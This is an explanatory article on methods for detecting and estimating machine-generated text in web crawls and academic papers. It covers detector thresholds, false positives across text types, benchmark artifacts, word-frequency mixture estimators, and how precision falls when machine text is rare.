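Visokay and colleagues compared Open Pangram and Binoculars on the same texts. Open Pangram detected 72.0% of fully machine-generated English texts from a public benchmark, and Binoculars detected 72.7%. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. Binoculars measures how surprising a text's words are on average, which a person can raise by changing a few words, while Open Pangram is a classifier trained on edited text to detect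 traces of a model alongside human writing.

Open Pangram was also three times as fast, scoring 30 pages a second on their equipment. At that speed, scoring one crawl of 2.14 billion pages would take more than two years, so researchers score samples.

### Setting a threshold on human text alone

The safest way to pick a threshold is to use only human text. The analyst scores a few thousand documents known to be written by people, then sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags only a chosen share of them. With 3,000 documents and a target of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags three.

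This method fixes the false-positive rate but not the sensitivity. Its advantage is that human text from before 2022 doesn't go out of date, whereas samples of machine text do whenever a new model appears. Hans and colleagues instead chose a threshold of 0.901 because it gave the highest accuracy on collections that were half human and half machine text, so it partly reflects the generators of 2023.

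*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) uses only human text to set a threshold for Binoculars. With a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.80. The "I have a dream" speech scores 0.81, so it would be classified as machine text under the older threshold and as human text under the newer one.

A false positive rate as low as 0.1% is hard to set precisely. With 3,000 human documents, the threshold depends on just three of them, and a different 3,000 could easily give a true rate of half or double the target, so it is worth checking the threshold on a second set of human texts. The Binoculars threshold that Cui and colleagues used produced seven false positives (0.09%) on 7,521 further documents.

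The human texts must also resemble the pages that the detector will score. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's English threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in crawls from before 2022. Even a correct false-positive rate isn't enough to calculate how many flags are right, since that also depends on how common machine-generated pages are.

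### Length, language and kind of text

Short texts are hard to classify because a score averaged over few tokens is noisy. As a rough rule, the noise halves when the text is four times as long. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars detected more machine text when given longer extracts of the same documents.

Changes in page length can distort the trend in the share of pages flagged. In the crawls that Visokay and colleagues sampled, the share of eligible pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% in 2019 to 54.3% in 2026. Because detectors miss less machine-generated text on long pages, the share of flagged pages would have risen somewhat even if the share of machine-generated pages had stayed the same. Comparing pages of similar length avoids this problem.

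Language makes a larger difference. On a benchmark of texts in languages other than English, Binoculars detected 15.1% of the machine texts, Open Pangram 36.3% and the commercial Pangram 4 70.8%. The machine texts came from models from about 2023, and the benchmark has no French, Spanish or Japanese. More than half of the non-English pages in the crawl sample are in languages that none of the researchers' validation texts cover. Hans and colleagues suspect that Binoculars fails because the Falcon models are weak in languages such as Urdu. It rarely flags human text in those languages either, so a low number of flags in them doesn't show that a corpus is clean.

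Differences in language don't always make detectors less accurate. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, and its accuracy was the same after someone corrected the grammar. In 2023, some commercial detectors flagged half or more of such essays as machine-generated.

A detector's average error rate hides differences between kinds of text. Some human writing is naturally predictable. Recipes follow a formula, and forum posts are short. A collection that gains many recipes could therefore seem to be gaining machine text. Detectors also make errors on different kinds of pages. Open Pangram has fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages, but more on .com pages.

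### A false-positive check for every section of a site

Cui and colleagues designed NormDetect for websites that screen users' posts and know which section each post belongs to. It makes two additions to Binoculars. One is a cleaning step, called normalisation, that converts unusual characters to standard ones before scoring, because people who want to evade detection sometimes alter a text in ways that a reader hardly notices.

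The other addition is a small classifier for each section, trained on labelled human and machine texts. It uses eight statistics from the Falcon models, including the text's length and how much the surprise varies from token to token. NormDetect combines the classifier's output with the Binoculars score, giving the classifier 40% of the weight. The researchers chose that weight on training data and considered only weights that kept false positives on human text to 0.5% or less.

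The test used RAID, a public benchmark with eight kinds of text, including news, recipes, reviews and Reddit posts. Only about one in twelve of the 600 machine-generated documents was unaltered. Each detector's threshold was set for 0.1% false positives on the same 3,000 human-written documents.

| Detector | Machine texts found | False positives in 7,521 human texts | Passed the section check |
|---|---|---|---|
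| Binoculars | 41.3% | 7 | Yes |
| Binoculars with normalisation | 50.5% | 7 | Yes |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | Yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | No |
| DeBERTa classifier | 82.8% | 7 | No |

Ordinary Binoculars detected 75.5% of the machine text among the unaltered documents, so alteration explains much of the low overall figure. NormDetect's gain of 5.0 points is statistically significant (95% interval 3.0 to 7.2 points), but close to half of the machine text still went undetected.

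Cui and colleagues checked each section separately because a low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate in one section. For each section, they calculated an upper bound on the false-positive rate, which is the highest true rate that would still produce so few false positives at least one time in twenty. The bound had to be 1% or less in every section. In a section with 1,000 human documents, four false positives give a bound of 0.91%, which passes, and five give 1.05%, which fails. Fast-DetectGPT, another detector based on frozen models, had too many false positives in the poetry and Reddit sections.

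The DeBERTa classifier, a language model that the researchers trained to separate human from machine text, failed the rule. This was a harsh result, because the classifier found far more machine text than NormDetect with one fewer false positive overall. Its worst bound was 1.20%, from two false positives among the benchmark's only 521 spare human reviews, so it seems to have failed because of a single review. A better reason for caution is that a classifier trained on labelled machine text may do worse on text from models it wasn't trained on, and RAID's generators date mostly from around 2023.

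Replacing the old Falcon models with newer ones made detection worse, so a better language model is evidently not better for measuring surprise. With a pair of Gemma 4 models, which Google released in 2026, normalised Binoculars found 1.3% of the machine texts and NormDetect found 14.3%.

NormDetect suits a forum better than a web corpus, because the type of page, such as a recipe or a review, isn't known in advance when crawling. The check is easier to reuse, since an analyst with enough old pages can calculate the same bound for each language, domain type and page length, and be suspicious of any group that fails.

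### How benchmarks flatter detectors

Most published accuracy figures come from benchmarks, and some benchmarks contain giveaways unrelated to the writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of English scientific text. They trained a simple statistical model on 27 superficial features, such as average word length and the number of commas and line breaks, none of which identified a particular word.

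On three sets of paper abstracts from the online archive arXiv, this model, based on superficial features, scored between 0.951 and 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best of three real detectors scored no higher than 0.868 on those sets. On the other seven sets, the best detector scored higher than the model, which still scored at least 0.833.

The cause was how people had assembled the data. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines of about 76 characters, while the generated ones came from the model as nearly unbroken blocks. In two of the three sets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-generated ones. A search for double spaces could have sorted one of those sets with 99% accuracy.

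Voznyuk and Grabovoy then tested whether existing detectors relied on such clues. They re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing any words. As a control, they re-wrapped the same abstracts in the machine style. For one public ChatGPT detector, the human style lowered the machine score by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the control did. It also reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct decisions, beyond those the control reversed. (The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27% as the share of decisions reversed, but in the results that range is the fall in the score.) An older detector for GPT-2 text was less affected, and RADAR, which was trained to withstand paraphrasing, was almost unaffected.

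A detector trained on such data can fail on other text. A classifier trained on the raw arXiv sets scored at least 0.995 on them, but it gave every text the same label on four benchmarks without the line-break clue. After the researchers standardised the formatting of the training data, its average score on those four rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The ChatGPT detector treats broken lines as a sign of human writing. In web corpora, a change in the software that extracts text from pages could therefore change how many pages the detector flags, even if the writing stays the same.

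Leftover chatbot phrases also give away machine-generated text. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) found telltale patterns in 98.5% of the texts by Anthropic's Claude in DetectRL, a popular benchmark. Most of the texts began with a phrase such as "Here is", followed by a description of the task, and some were refusals to do the task. The benchmark's creators had not removed these patterns.

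A classifier trained on the Claude texts was 99.9% accurate. But when Dingfelder and Riess put an opening phrase typical of those texts in front of 560 human texts, it labelled only 12.1% of them as human. A classifier trained on cleaned data got 97.1% right. Training on the uncleaned data made little difference when they tested classifiers on other kinds of text. The classifier had apparently learned real features of machine writing as well as the opening phrase, but the phrase overrode them.

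### Pages that people and programs wrote together

In an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, cited by Thai and colleagues, about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change the user's own text. Mixed writing is therefore common, and it takes two forms. A person may write one paragraph and have a chatbot write the next, so each sentence has a clear origin. Or a chatbot may rephrase a whole text, so every sentence expresses a person's idea in a program's words, and there is no good way to decide which words are the machine's.

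A single score can't distinguish heavy editing of part of a page from light editing of the whole page. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of machine editing as the product of how much of the text a model edited and how heavily it edited that part. A complete rewrite of a tenth of a page and a light edit of the whole page could both score 0.1. A score of 0.3 from Open Pangram means that the text resembles human texts that a model has changed to roughly that degree. It doesn't mean that a program wrote 30% of the words, or that there is a 30% chance that it wrote the page.

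Scoring a page in windows helps when machine passages are long and separate, but it isn't reliable for every sentence. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a trial of Pangram 4.1 on an article that openly quotes ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93% human, which may be fair for the document as a whole, but some of the quotations were in segments it confidently labelled human. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. These trials are too few to establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat a sentence's label as proof of who wrote it.

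Detectors also score a page on its wording, regardless of where its content came from. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Pangram 4.1 classified 96.0% of texts as human when people had written up ideas from a model. A page can therefore count as human writing even if a chatbot supplied its argument and facts, including any it made up.

Errors on human text are more common in the middle of the scale. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labeled university application essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but their false-positive rates were much higher when "mixed" also counted as a flag. An estimate that includes edited pages therefore needs a larger correction for false positives than one limited to pages that a program mostly wrote.

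Someone monitoring a corpus with Open Pangram can count pages above two thresholds, such as 0.16 and 0.63, after checking both on old pages. If the share above 0.16 rises while the share above 0.63 stays level, the most likely explanation is that more people are having chatbots edit their pages. A count with one threshold would not show this difference.

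## Signals that appear only across many documents

A detector scores each page separately, so it can't use anything that pages have in common. For example, the phrase "for long periods of time" on one page doesn't indicate who wrote it, but if a collection contains that phrase three times as often as ordinary human writing does, language models are one possible explanation. These signals can't establish who wrote a particular page, but most take little compute, and some can be used directly to estimate how much machine text a collection contains.

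### Ranking documents by shared phrases

The method that Gallé and colleagues proposed in 2021 uses repeated phrases to train a detector without any labelled machine text:

1. Find every string of at least 20 characters that occurs at least three times in the collection and isn't part of a longer repeated string. "In the latter part of the" is one example from their data.
2. Pick 20 of these strings at random and label every document that contains one as machine-generated. This gives roughly 60 documents.
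3. Label the same number of other documents as human. They come from a set of known human text if there is one, and otherwise from the collection at random.
4. Train a classifier on the two groups and run it on every document.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new random pick, and do this 10 to 100 times. Then rank the documents by how many of the classifiers labelled them machine-generated.

The researchers tested this on their mix of Gutenberg passages and GPT-2 continuations. Each opening was the first two sentences of a paragraph and appeared with only one of its two continuations, cut to 300 characters. Each version of the test had 30,000 to 34,000 passages.

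GPT-2 picked its words in one of two ways. In top-k sampling it chose among the 10 most probable next words. In nucleus sampling it chose among the most probable words that together made up 80% of the probability, which may be a single word after "once upon a" and hundreds at the start of a sentence. These are the results for the largest of the three GPT-2 models:

| Selected passages | Written by GPT-2 with top-k | Written by GPT-2 with nucleus sampling |
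|---|---|---|
| All that contain a repeated phrase | 71.3% | 57.6% |
| First 5,000 in the ranking, with some known human text | Over 90% | Over 80% |

Half of the passages came from GPT-2, so picking at random would score 50%. For nucleus sampling, the repeated phrases alone are hardly better than that. They also can't be used to rank passages, because no passage contained more than one repeated phrase. The known human text was 5% of the human passages. Without it, the figure for nucleus sampling dropped to about 70% for a similar number of passages.

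The classifiers probably do better than the inaccurate labels they were trained on because the wrongly labelled passages come from dozens of authors with little in common, while the correctly labelled ones all come from GPT-2. What the labelled passages share is therefore mostly GPT-2's style, which a classifier can recognise even in passages that contain no repeated phrase. Each classifier also makes mistakes that depend on its particular 20 phrases, and these partly cancel when the classifiers vote.

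### Why a model repeats itself

GPT-2 used single words at nearly the same rates as people do. Its text differed from human text only in longer sequences of words, and the difference grew with the length of the sequence.

The way the program picks words partly explains why its texts share long phrases. Both sampling methods discard improbable words, so two texts that reach a similar point are more likely to continue in the same way. Top-k, which samples from at most 10 words, produced less varied text than nucleus sampling, and its output was easier to detect. But Gallé and colleagues also sampled from GPT-2's full vocabulary. Those texts still shared more long phrases with each other than the human texts did, even though they used more varied words on average.

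The researchers' other suggestion covers that case by treating the model as a single author who has written half of the collection. Two sentences from *Moby-Dick* aren't enough to make GPT-2 write like Melville, so some of its own habits remain in every continuation. On this view, 5,000 blog posts by one person could produce the same signal in a corpus.

### Repetition in newer models

GPT-2 is long obsolete, so the precision figures above are only of historical interest. Later studies have counted repetition in newer models' text but have not repeated the ranking. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared 8 million words and punctuation marks from various language models with the same amount of human text. The number of different four-word sequences was 69% of the total number of four-word sequences in the machine text and 89% in the human text. The phrase "one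 of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text.

Some of this gap may come from how the machine collection was built. Several models answered the same set of prompts, and answers to the same prompt are bound to share phrases. Web pages, by contrast, start from the requests of millions of different people.

Machine-generated documents in a web corpus also come from many models, which weakens the signal further. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) found that each of six models used fewer different words and word pairs than people did, but that the six together had about as rich a vocabulary as the human writers. Pooling probably exaggerates the richness of the combined vocabulary, since a larger sample contains more distinct words whoever wrote it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models' answers on a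 scale where 1 means that two different models resemble each other as much as two answers from the same model do. The score is 0.905 for meaning but only 0.341 for one measure of shared wording. The models gave much the same answers in different words, so a search for exact repeats would miss most of the similarity.

A few phrases are common in text from different companies' models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in English text from a range of models. Searches can also look for repeated grammar instead of repeated words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces every word with its part of speech, so that "a testament to the" and "an answer to the" become the same sequence, and then counts the share of texts that contain at least one common sequence. This should work better in a corpus that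 mixes text from different models, because *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* found that models resemble each other closely in grammar.

Using repeated phrases as a signal on web pages requires different thresholds. Three occurrences is a sensible minimum for 30,000 short passages, but in a crawl of 2 billion pages almost every ordinary 20-character phrase occurs at least three times. It makes more sense to compare each phrase's count with its count in an equally large sample of pages from before 2022.

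Quotation and copying are a bigger problem. The longest repeats on the web are licences, cookie notices, Bible verses, song lyrics and agency news stories, and people wrote nearly all of them. Removing duplicate pages first eliminates only some of these, because a quotation can appear in an otherwise original page. Counting each phrase once per website helps with menus and notices. For the rest, someone has to read the phrases at the top of the list, which takes less time than reading the pages.

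### Marker words and punctuation

Counting particular words is even simpler than searching for repeats. Bestvater and colleagues counted em dashes in Common Crawl, along with sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" and 27 words and phrases that language models use especially often, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", but also "key" and "significant". The table gives uses per 10,000 words on pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

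| Crawls | Em dashes | Marker words | "Not just X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 5.79 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Second half of 2023 | 4.20 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| First half of 2024 | 5.32 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.58 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| First half of 2025 | 6.30 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Second half of 2025 | 8.58 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| January to July 2026 | 11.19 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

Pew Research Center says that the marker words have more than doubled since 2023 and that "not just X" has nearly tripled. Both claims depend on the first row, which is the weakest because only a small minority of pages carry a publication date, and in early 2023 few of those can have been newer than November 2022. Measured from the second half of 2023, marker words rose by 21% and "not just X" by 26%. Em dashes rose by a factor of 2.7 over the same period, so their increase doesn't depend on the first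 row.

The series also leaves out every page from before ChatGPT, so it has no baseline for how much these counts drifted when people wrote nearly everything. Counting dated pages from 2019 to 2022 in the same way would provide one.

In 2026, marker words and "not just X" became less common, although Open Pangram flagged a larger share of pages than before. Models may have changed, people may be deleting the best-known giveaways before they publish, or the mix of dated pages may have shifted. A team that counted only marker words and "not just X" would have concluded that machine text was declining.

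Developers can quickly train a model to avoid overused words and phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 stories written by Google's Gemma 3 model with human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the model's stories, mostly because people hardly ever use it. The researchers then trained the model away from a list of its overused patterns, which removed about 90% of them with less than a 1% loss in writing quality. The lists of overused phrases were similar within a family of models but differed between families, so a list made for one company's model may be of little use for another's.

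Quotation affects these counts too. Thousands of articles explain that chatbots overuse "delve", and every one of them contains the word.

### From a word count to a share

A rise in a word's frequency can be converted into an estimate of the share of machine text. Let h be the share of human documents that contain the word, m the share of machine documents that contain it, and s the unknown machine share of the collection. The share of all documents that contain the word is then

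observed rate = (1 − s) × h + s × m

and solving for s gives

s = (observed rate − h) ÷ (m − h)

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, apply this to 1.2 million open-access papers. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these". A straight line through the figures for 2018 to 2022 predicts 33%, which serves as the human rate. The gap is 17 points, but the estimate also needs the rate in machine text, which nobody can observe directly:

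| Assumed rate of "these" in machine text | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17 ÷ 67 = 25% |
| 80% | 17 ÷ 47 = 36% |
| 60% | 17 ÷ 27 = 63% |

No word can appear in more than 100% of documents, so 25% is a minimum that doesn't depend on any assumption about machine text. The table also shows that a word models use only slightly more than people do is a poor choice, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. With a sample of 1,000 abstracts, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, and dividing by 0.27 raises the error in the estimated share to nearly 6 points.

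Many researchers estimate the share of machine-generated text by having a model write or rewrite sample texts, so the estimate depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated 35% and 18%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) puts the 2026 share at 77% to 97% if models drafted the abstracts, but at 66% to 90% if they rewrote people's drafts. The full range for the first case runs from 58% to above 100%. A share above 100% is impossible, so the actual machine text must contain more of these words than the sample texts did. The rise itself is much better supported than any of these shares. As a placebo test, the Korean study ran its calculation on years before language models and found an excess of at most 2.9 points.

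### Avoiding the machine rate

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the papers that contain at least one word from a large set of marker words. As the set grows, nearly every machine-edited paper contains at least one, so the minimum approaches the true share. If the set gets too large, nearly every human paper contains one as well, and the estimate becomes unstable. They try sets of different sizes, discard those with a standard error above 2.5 points and keep the highest minimum that remains.

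By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of language model use in December 2025. These figures are far above the share of papers mostly written by a model, because a paper counts even if a model only edited one paragraph. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

In simulations with a known share, the method was always within two points of the right answer. But the simulations assumed that human writers kept using words at the same rates as before, which is the assumption most likely to fail. In one of the fixed word sets, 83% of all papers already contained a marker word in 2022, and 95% did in 2025. With a human rate of 83%, the estimated share is 12 ÷ 17, or 71%. If people had raised their own rate by five points, to 88%, by copying what they read, the estimate would fall to 7 ÷ 12, or 58%.

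Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to use words that language models overuse in their own speech, and other evidence that some authors avoid those words. Copying makes the estimate too high and avoidance makes it too low, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. The researchers expect both to be smaller than the effect of direct editing, and their figures agree with surveys, one of which found that more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing in mid-2025. Even so, the straight line from 2018 to 2022 will become a worse guide to human writing every year.

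### Fitting hundreds of words at once

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known version of the mixture estimate in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a study of peer reviews of AI conference papers. They used reviews from before ChatGPT as the human sample. For the machine sample, they had ChatGPT review the same papers with the same instructions. In each sample, they measured how often each adjective occurred in a sentence.

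From these rates they calculate two probabilities for each sentence x in a new set of reviews. P(x) is the probability of its particular adjectives if a person wrote it, and Q(x) is the probability if ChatGPT did. For any machine share s, the fit to the whole collection is

fit(s) = sum over all sentences of log[(1 − s) × P(x) + s × Q(x)]

and the estimate is the value of s with the best fit, a technique called maximum likelihood. With a single word, this gives the same answer as the formula for s above. With hundreds of adjectives, the ones that differ most between the two samples have the most influence. At no point does anyone have to decide who wrote a particular sentence.

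To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and ChatGPT reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% machine text. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points, even for conferences whose reviews they hadn't used to set the rates. A classifier trained on the same data and two existing detectors did worse, with errors of at least 6.2 points on the conference that supplied the training data. Counting adjectives also takes about a ten-millionth of the computing power.

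| Reviews for | Last conference before ChatGPT | First conference after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |

The percentages are shares of sentences. The first column should be zero, so its values show the method's error when there is no machine text. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no clear rise. The estimate barely changed when ChatGPT corrected only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, but when ChatGPT expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full text, the method counted nearly all of the result as machine text. The rise could therefore come from reviewers who used ChatGPT to phrase their own opinions.

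*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applies the same approach outside universities. It estimates that by late 2024, about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies came from language models, as did up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had levelled off by then, either because people had stopped adopting the tools or because newer models had become harder to detect. The study doesn't determine which, and an estimator fitted to text from older models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

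*Beyond Via* (2026) partly addresses this problem by allowing for several models at once. It divides each word's observed frequency by the frequency predicted for human text. Suppose that 70% of a collection is human text, 20% comes from a model that uses a certain word twice as often as people do, and 10% comes from a model that uses it five times as often. The ratio for that word is 0.7 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.6. Each word gives one such equation, and with enough words a program can estimate the share of text from each source. This works only if the models differ in their choice of words, and a model left out of the equations will still distort the result.

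*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (July 2026) instead estimates a separate share of machine-generated text for each scientific paper. It cites earlier tests with errors below 3.5%. But a paper has only a few hundred sentences, so its estimate must be noisier than one for a whole collection. Per-paper estimates also bring back the temptation to accuse individual authors.

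### When the subject changes

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran Liang's estimator on journal papers from 2021, when practically none of the text was machine-generated. They got the rates for machine text by having a ChatGPT model rephrase abstracts from 2020. Across groups of papers sorted by country and field, the average estimate was 4.4%. It was below 1% in mathematics and physics, but 17% in economics and management and equally high in the arts, humanities and education. The estimate was 9% for papers from the United States and 1% or less for papers from Russia.

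Economics writing evidently resembled ChatGPT's output a little even before ChatGPT existed, which inflates estimates of machine text. A collection that was half physics and half economics would have an estimated machine share of about 9% even if it contained no machine text. If economics grew to four-fifths of the collection, the estimate would rise to about 14%, which would look just like contamination. The mix of sites in a web crawl changes all the time, so a corpus that gained travel blogs and lost forum posts could show the same false trend.

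Wu and Yao correct for this by measuring the human and machine rates separately for each country and field. The average error on 2021 papers stayed at 4% to 5%, but its standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.6. An error that is similar across groups is much easier to subtract. Web pages could be grouped by language, type of site and kind of page, as long as each group has enough old pages to set its own rates.

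### Scoring a corpus from its text alone

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, combine several signals of this kind into one score for a corpus. The score needs no machine text for training, only a reference sample of human text from before language models. It uses three statistics:

- The variety of the vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the number of all words.
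- How steeply frequency falls from the commonest phrases to the rarest. Models use fewer rare phrases, which makes the fall steeper.
- How much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. They tend to disagree less about machine text.

The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the corpus and the reference sample, which is a distance that takes account of how much each statistic normally varies and how the statistics vary together:

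score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the list of the three statistics for the corpus, μ is their average in the reference sample, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each statistic varies in human text and how they vary together. If the three were uncorrelated, the score would be the square root of the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. A corpus 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the reference averages would then score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

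One weakness of the score is that it measures distance but not direction, so a corpus with an unusually rich vocabulary can score 3 just as easily as one with a poor vocabulary. Adding poems or contracts to a corpus could also raise its score, even if none of the text is machine-generated. The software reports how much each statistic contributed, so a user can at least examine why a corpus scored high.

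The main test used text from model families that played no part in the scoring. For each generator, the researchers removed any related model from the panel of three. The score then separated machine documents from human ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a random machine document scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, each test had only 12 human and 12 machine documents, and repeating it with different random choices moved the result by 0.05 to 0.15. The largest generator had 135 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, so the tests provide very little evidence about text from a current chatbot.

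Combining the statistics didn't help in the one test that compared them. Myakala and colleagues built 36 small corpora with known shares of repetitive template text and ranked them by each score. Vocabulary variety alone had a rank correlation of 0.969 with the true share, and the combined score had 0.930. They argue that templates are easy to detect with a vocabulary count and that fluent machine text would require the other two statistics. That is plausible, but they haven't yet shown it, and they haven't compared SynthSentry with simply averaging Binoculars scores over a corpus.

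Their most useful result is that the threshold should be set on different human documents from those that supply the reference averages. When they used the same 15 documents for both, aiming for 5% false positives, the score flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. When they set the threshold on a separate set of 100 human documents, the false positive rate was between 4% and 7% for all six kinds of text, although for news that was a rise from zero. Most of these texts came from templates too, but reusing the reference documents is an easy mistake to make with any detector.

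The panel of language models is also slow. On one ordinary processor core, it needs between 3,700 and 7,000 hours to process a billion tokens, compared with less than three hours for the other two statistics. Graphics processors would shorten this considerably, but for a large crawl it makes sense to run the two faster statistics on everything and the panel only where their results look unusual. The output measures distance from old human text, and converting it into a percentage of machine-generated documents requires further measurements.

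## What goes wrong when detectors are tested on equal halves

Half of the passages that Gallé and colleagues ranked came from GPT-2, and developers still test detectors on mixes like this. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for comparing detectors, starts from 2,000 texts, half by people and half by a language model. Equal halves are convenient for measuring sensitivity and the false-positive rate, since neither estimate relies on a small group. But the precision measured on such a test set applies only to collections that are also half machine text.

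### Precision at different prevalences

Take a collection of N documents and call the prevalence π, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. The collection contains πN machine-generated documents, and the detector flags sπN of them. It also contains (1 − π)N human documents, and the detector wrongly flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

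precision = sπ ÷ [sπ + f(1 − π)]

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for websites. Suppose that programs wrote most of the text on 500 of 10,000 sites, and that a detector flags all 500 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500. That adds 95 wrong flags, so about one in six of its flags is wrong.

The table gives the precision of that detector and of two weaker ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram detects 72.5% of English text written entirely by a model. Its false-positive rate on old English-only pages is 4.5%.

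| Prevalence | Finds 100%, wrongly flags 1% | Finds 72.5%, wrongly flags 1% | Finds 72.5%, wrongly flags 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 46% |
| 25% | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 94% |

All three detectors look excellent when tested on equal halves of human and machine text. When only 5% of the text is machine-generated, missing a quarter of it lowers precision by only 5 points, but raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.5% lowers precision by another 33 points.

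The formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

correct flags per wrong flag = (s ÷ f) × π ÷ (1 − π)

In a balanced test set the last part, π ÷ (1 − π), equals 1, so the odds are s ÷ f. The precision on equal halves is therefore enough to work out the precision at another prevalence. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) uses a detector that flags 95% of machine-generated essays and 5% of human ones. On equal halves it makes 19 correct flags for each wrong one, a precision of 95%. If 1% of essays are machine-generated, it makes 19 correct flags for every 99 wrong ones, and precision drops to 16%.

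Researchers sometimes assume that a detector's precision on one collection will hold on another. *Beyond speculation* (2025), a study of machine-generated disinformation in many languages, found a precision of at least 93% on labelled test sets, then assumed that at least 93% of the flags on unlabelled posts were correct. This holds only if the posts contain at least as large a share of machine text as the test sets did. If a test set was half machine text, a precision of 93% would fall to 41% if only 5% of the posts were machine text.

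A very low false-positive rate largely solves the problem. The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages that Visokay and colleagues took from crawls before 2022. At that rate, even a detector that found 72.5% of machine text would have a precision of about 97% at a prevalence of 0.5%. But a small test set can't show that a false-positive rate is this low, and the final test in *MGTEVAL* uses only about 100 human texts.

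### Good scores and bad thresholds

Many studies report AUROC, which compares one machine document with one human document at a time, so the proportion of machine text in the collection has almost no effect on it. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) trained simple classifiers on about 1.8 million machine texts and 5,261 human ones, then repeated the comparison with only 5,261 machine texts. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.018. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing how well detectors separate the two kinds of text, but it doesn't measure how many flags will be wrong.

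Accuracy on equal halves can also lead a developer to the wrong threshold. In results for Binoculars on the RAID benchmark that He and colleagues cite, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of missed machine texts from 20% to 27%. These are the consequences:

| False-positive rate | Accuracy on equal halves | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | 46% |
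| 1% | 86.0% | 79% |

Choosing the threshold with the best accuracy on equal halves of human and machine text would give a false-positive rate of 5%. In a collection with 5% machine text, more than half of the flags would then be wrong. Hans and colleagues chose the default Binoculars threshold by the same method.

The choice between two detectors can change in the same way. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble finds slightly more of the generated images, but its false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. Their error rates imply a precision on equal halves of 99% for the single detector and 94% for the ensemble. If only 1% of the images were generated, precision would fall to 57% and 13% respectively.

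### Repeated phrases when machine text is rare

Gallé and colleagues name "the balanced assumption of the training set" as a limitation of their work. In their harder test, GPT-2 had written 57.6% of the 4,856 passages that contained a repeated phrase, or 1.36 for each human-written one. If GPT-2 had written only 5% of the collection, the odds would be 1.36 × 5 ÷ 95, or 0.07, and about 7% of the passages with repeated phrases would be machine-generated, compared with 5% of passages chosen at random. For the easier kind of GPT-2 text, the share would fall from 71.3% to about 12%.

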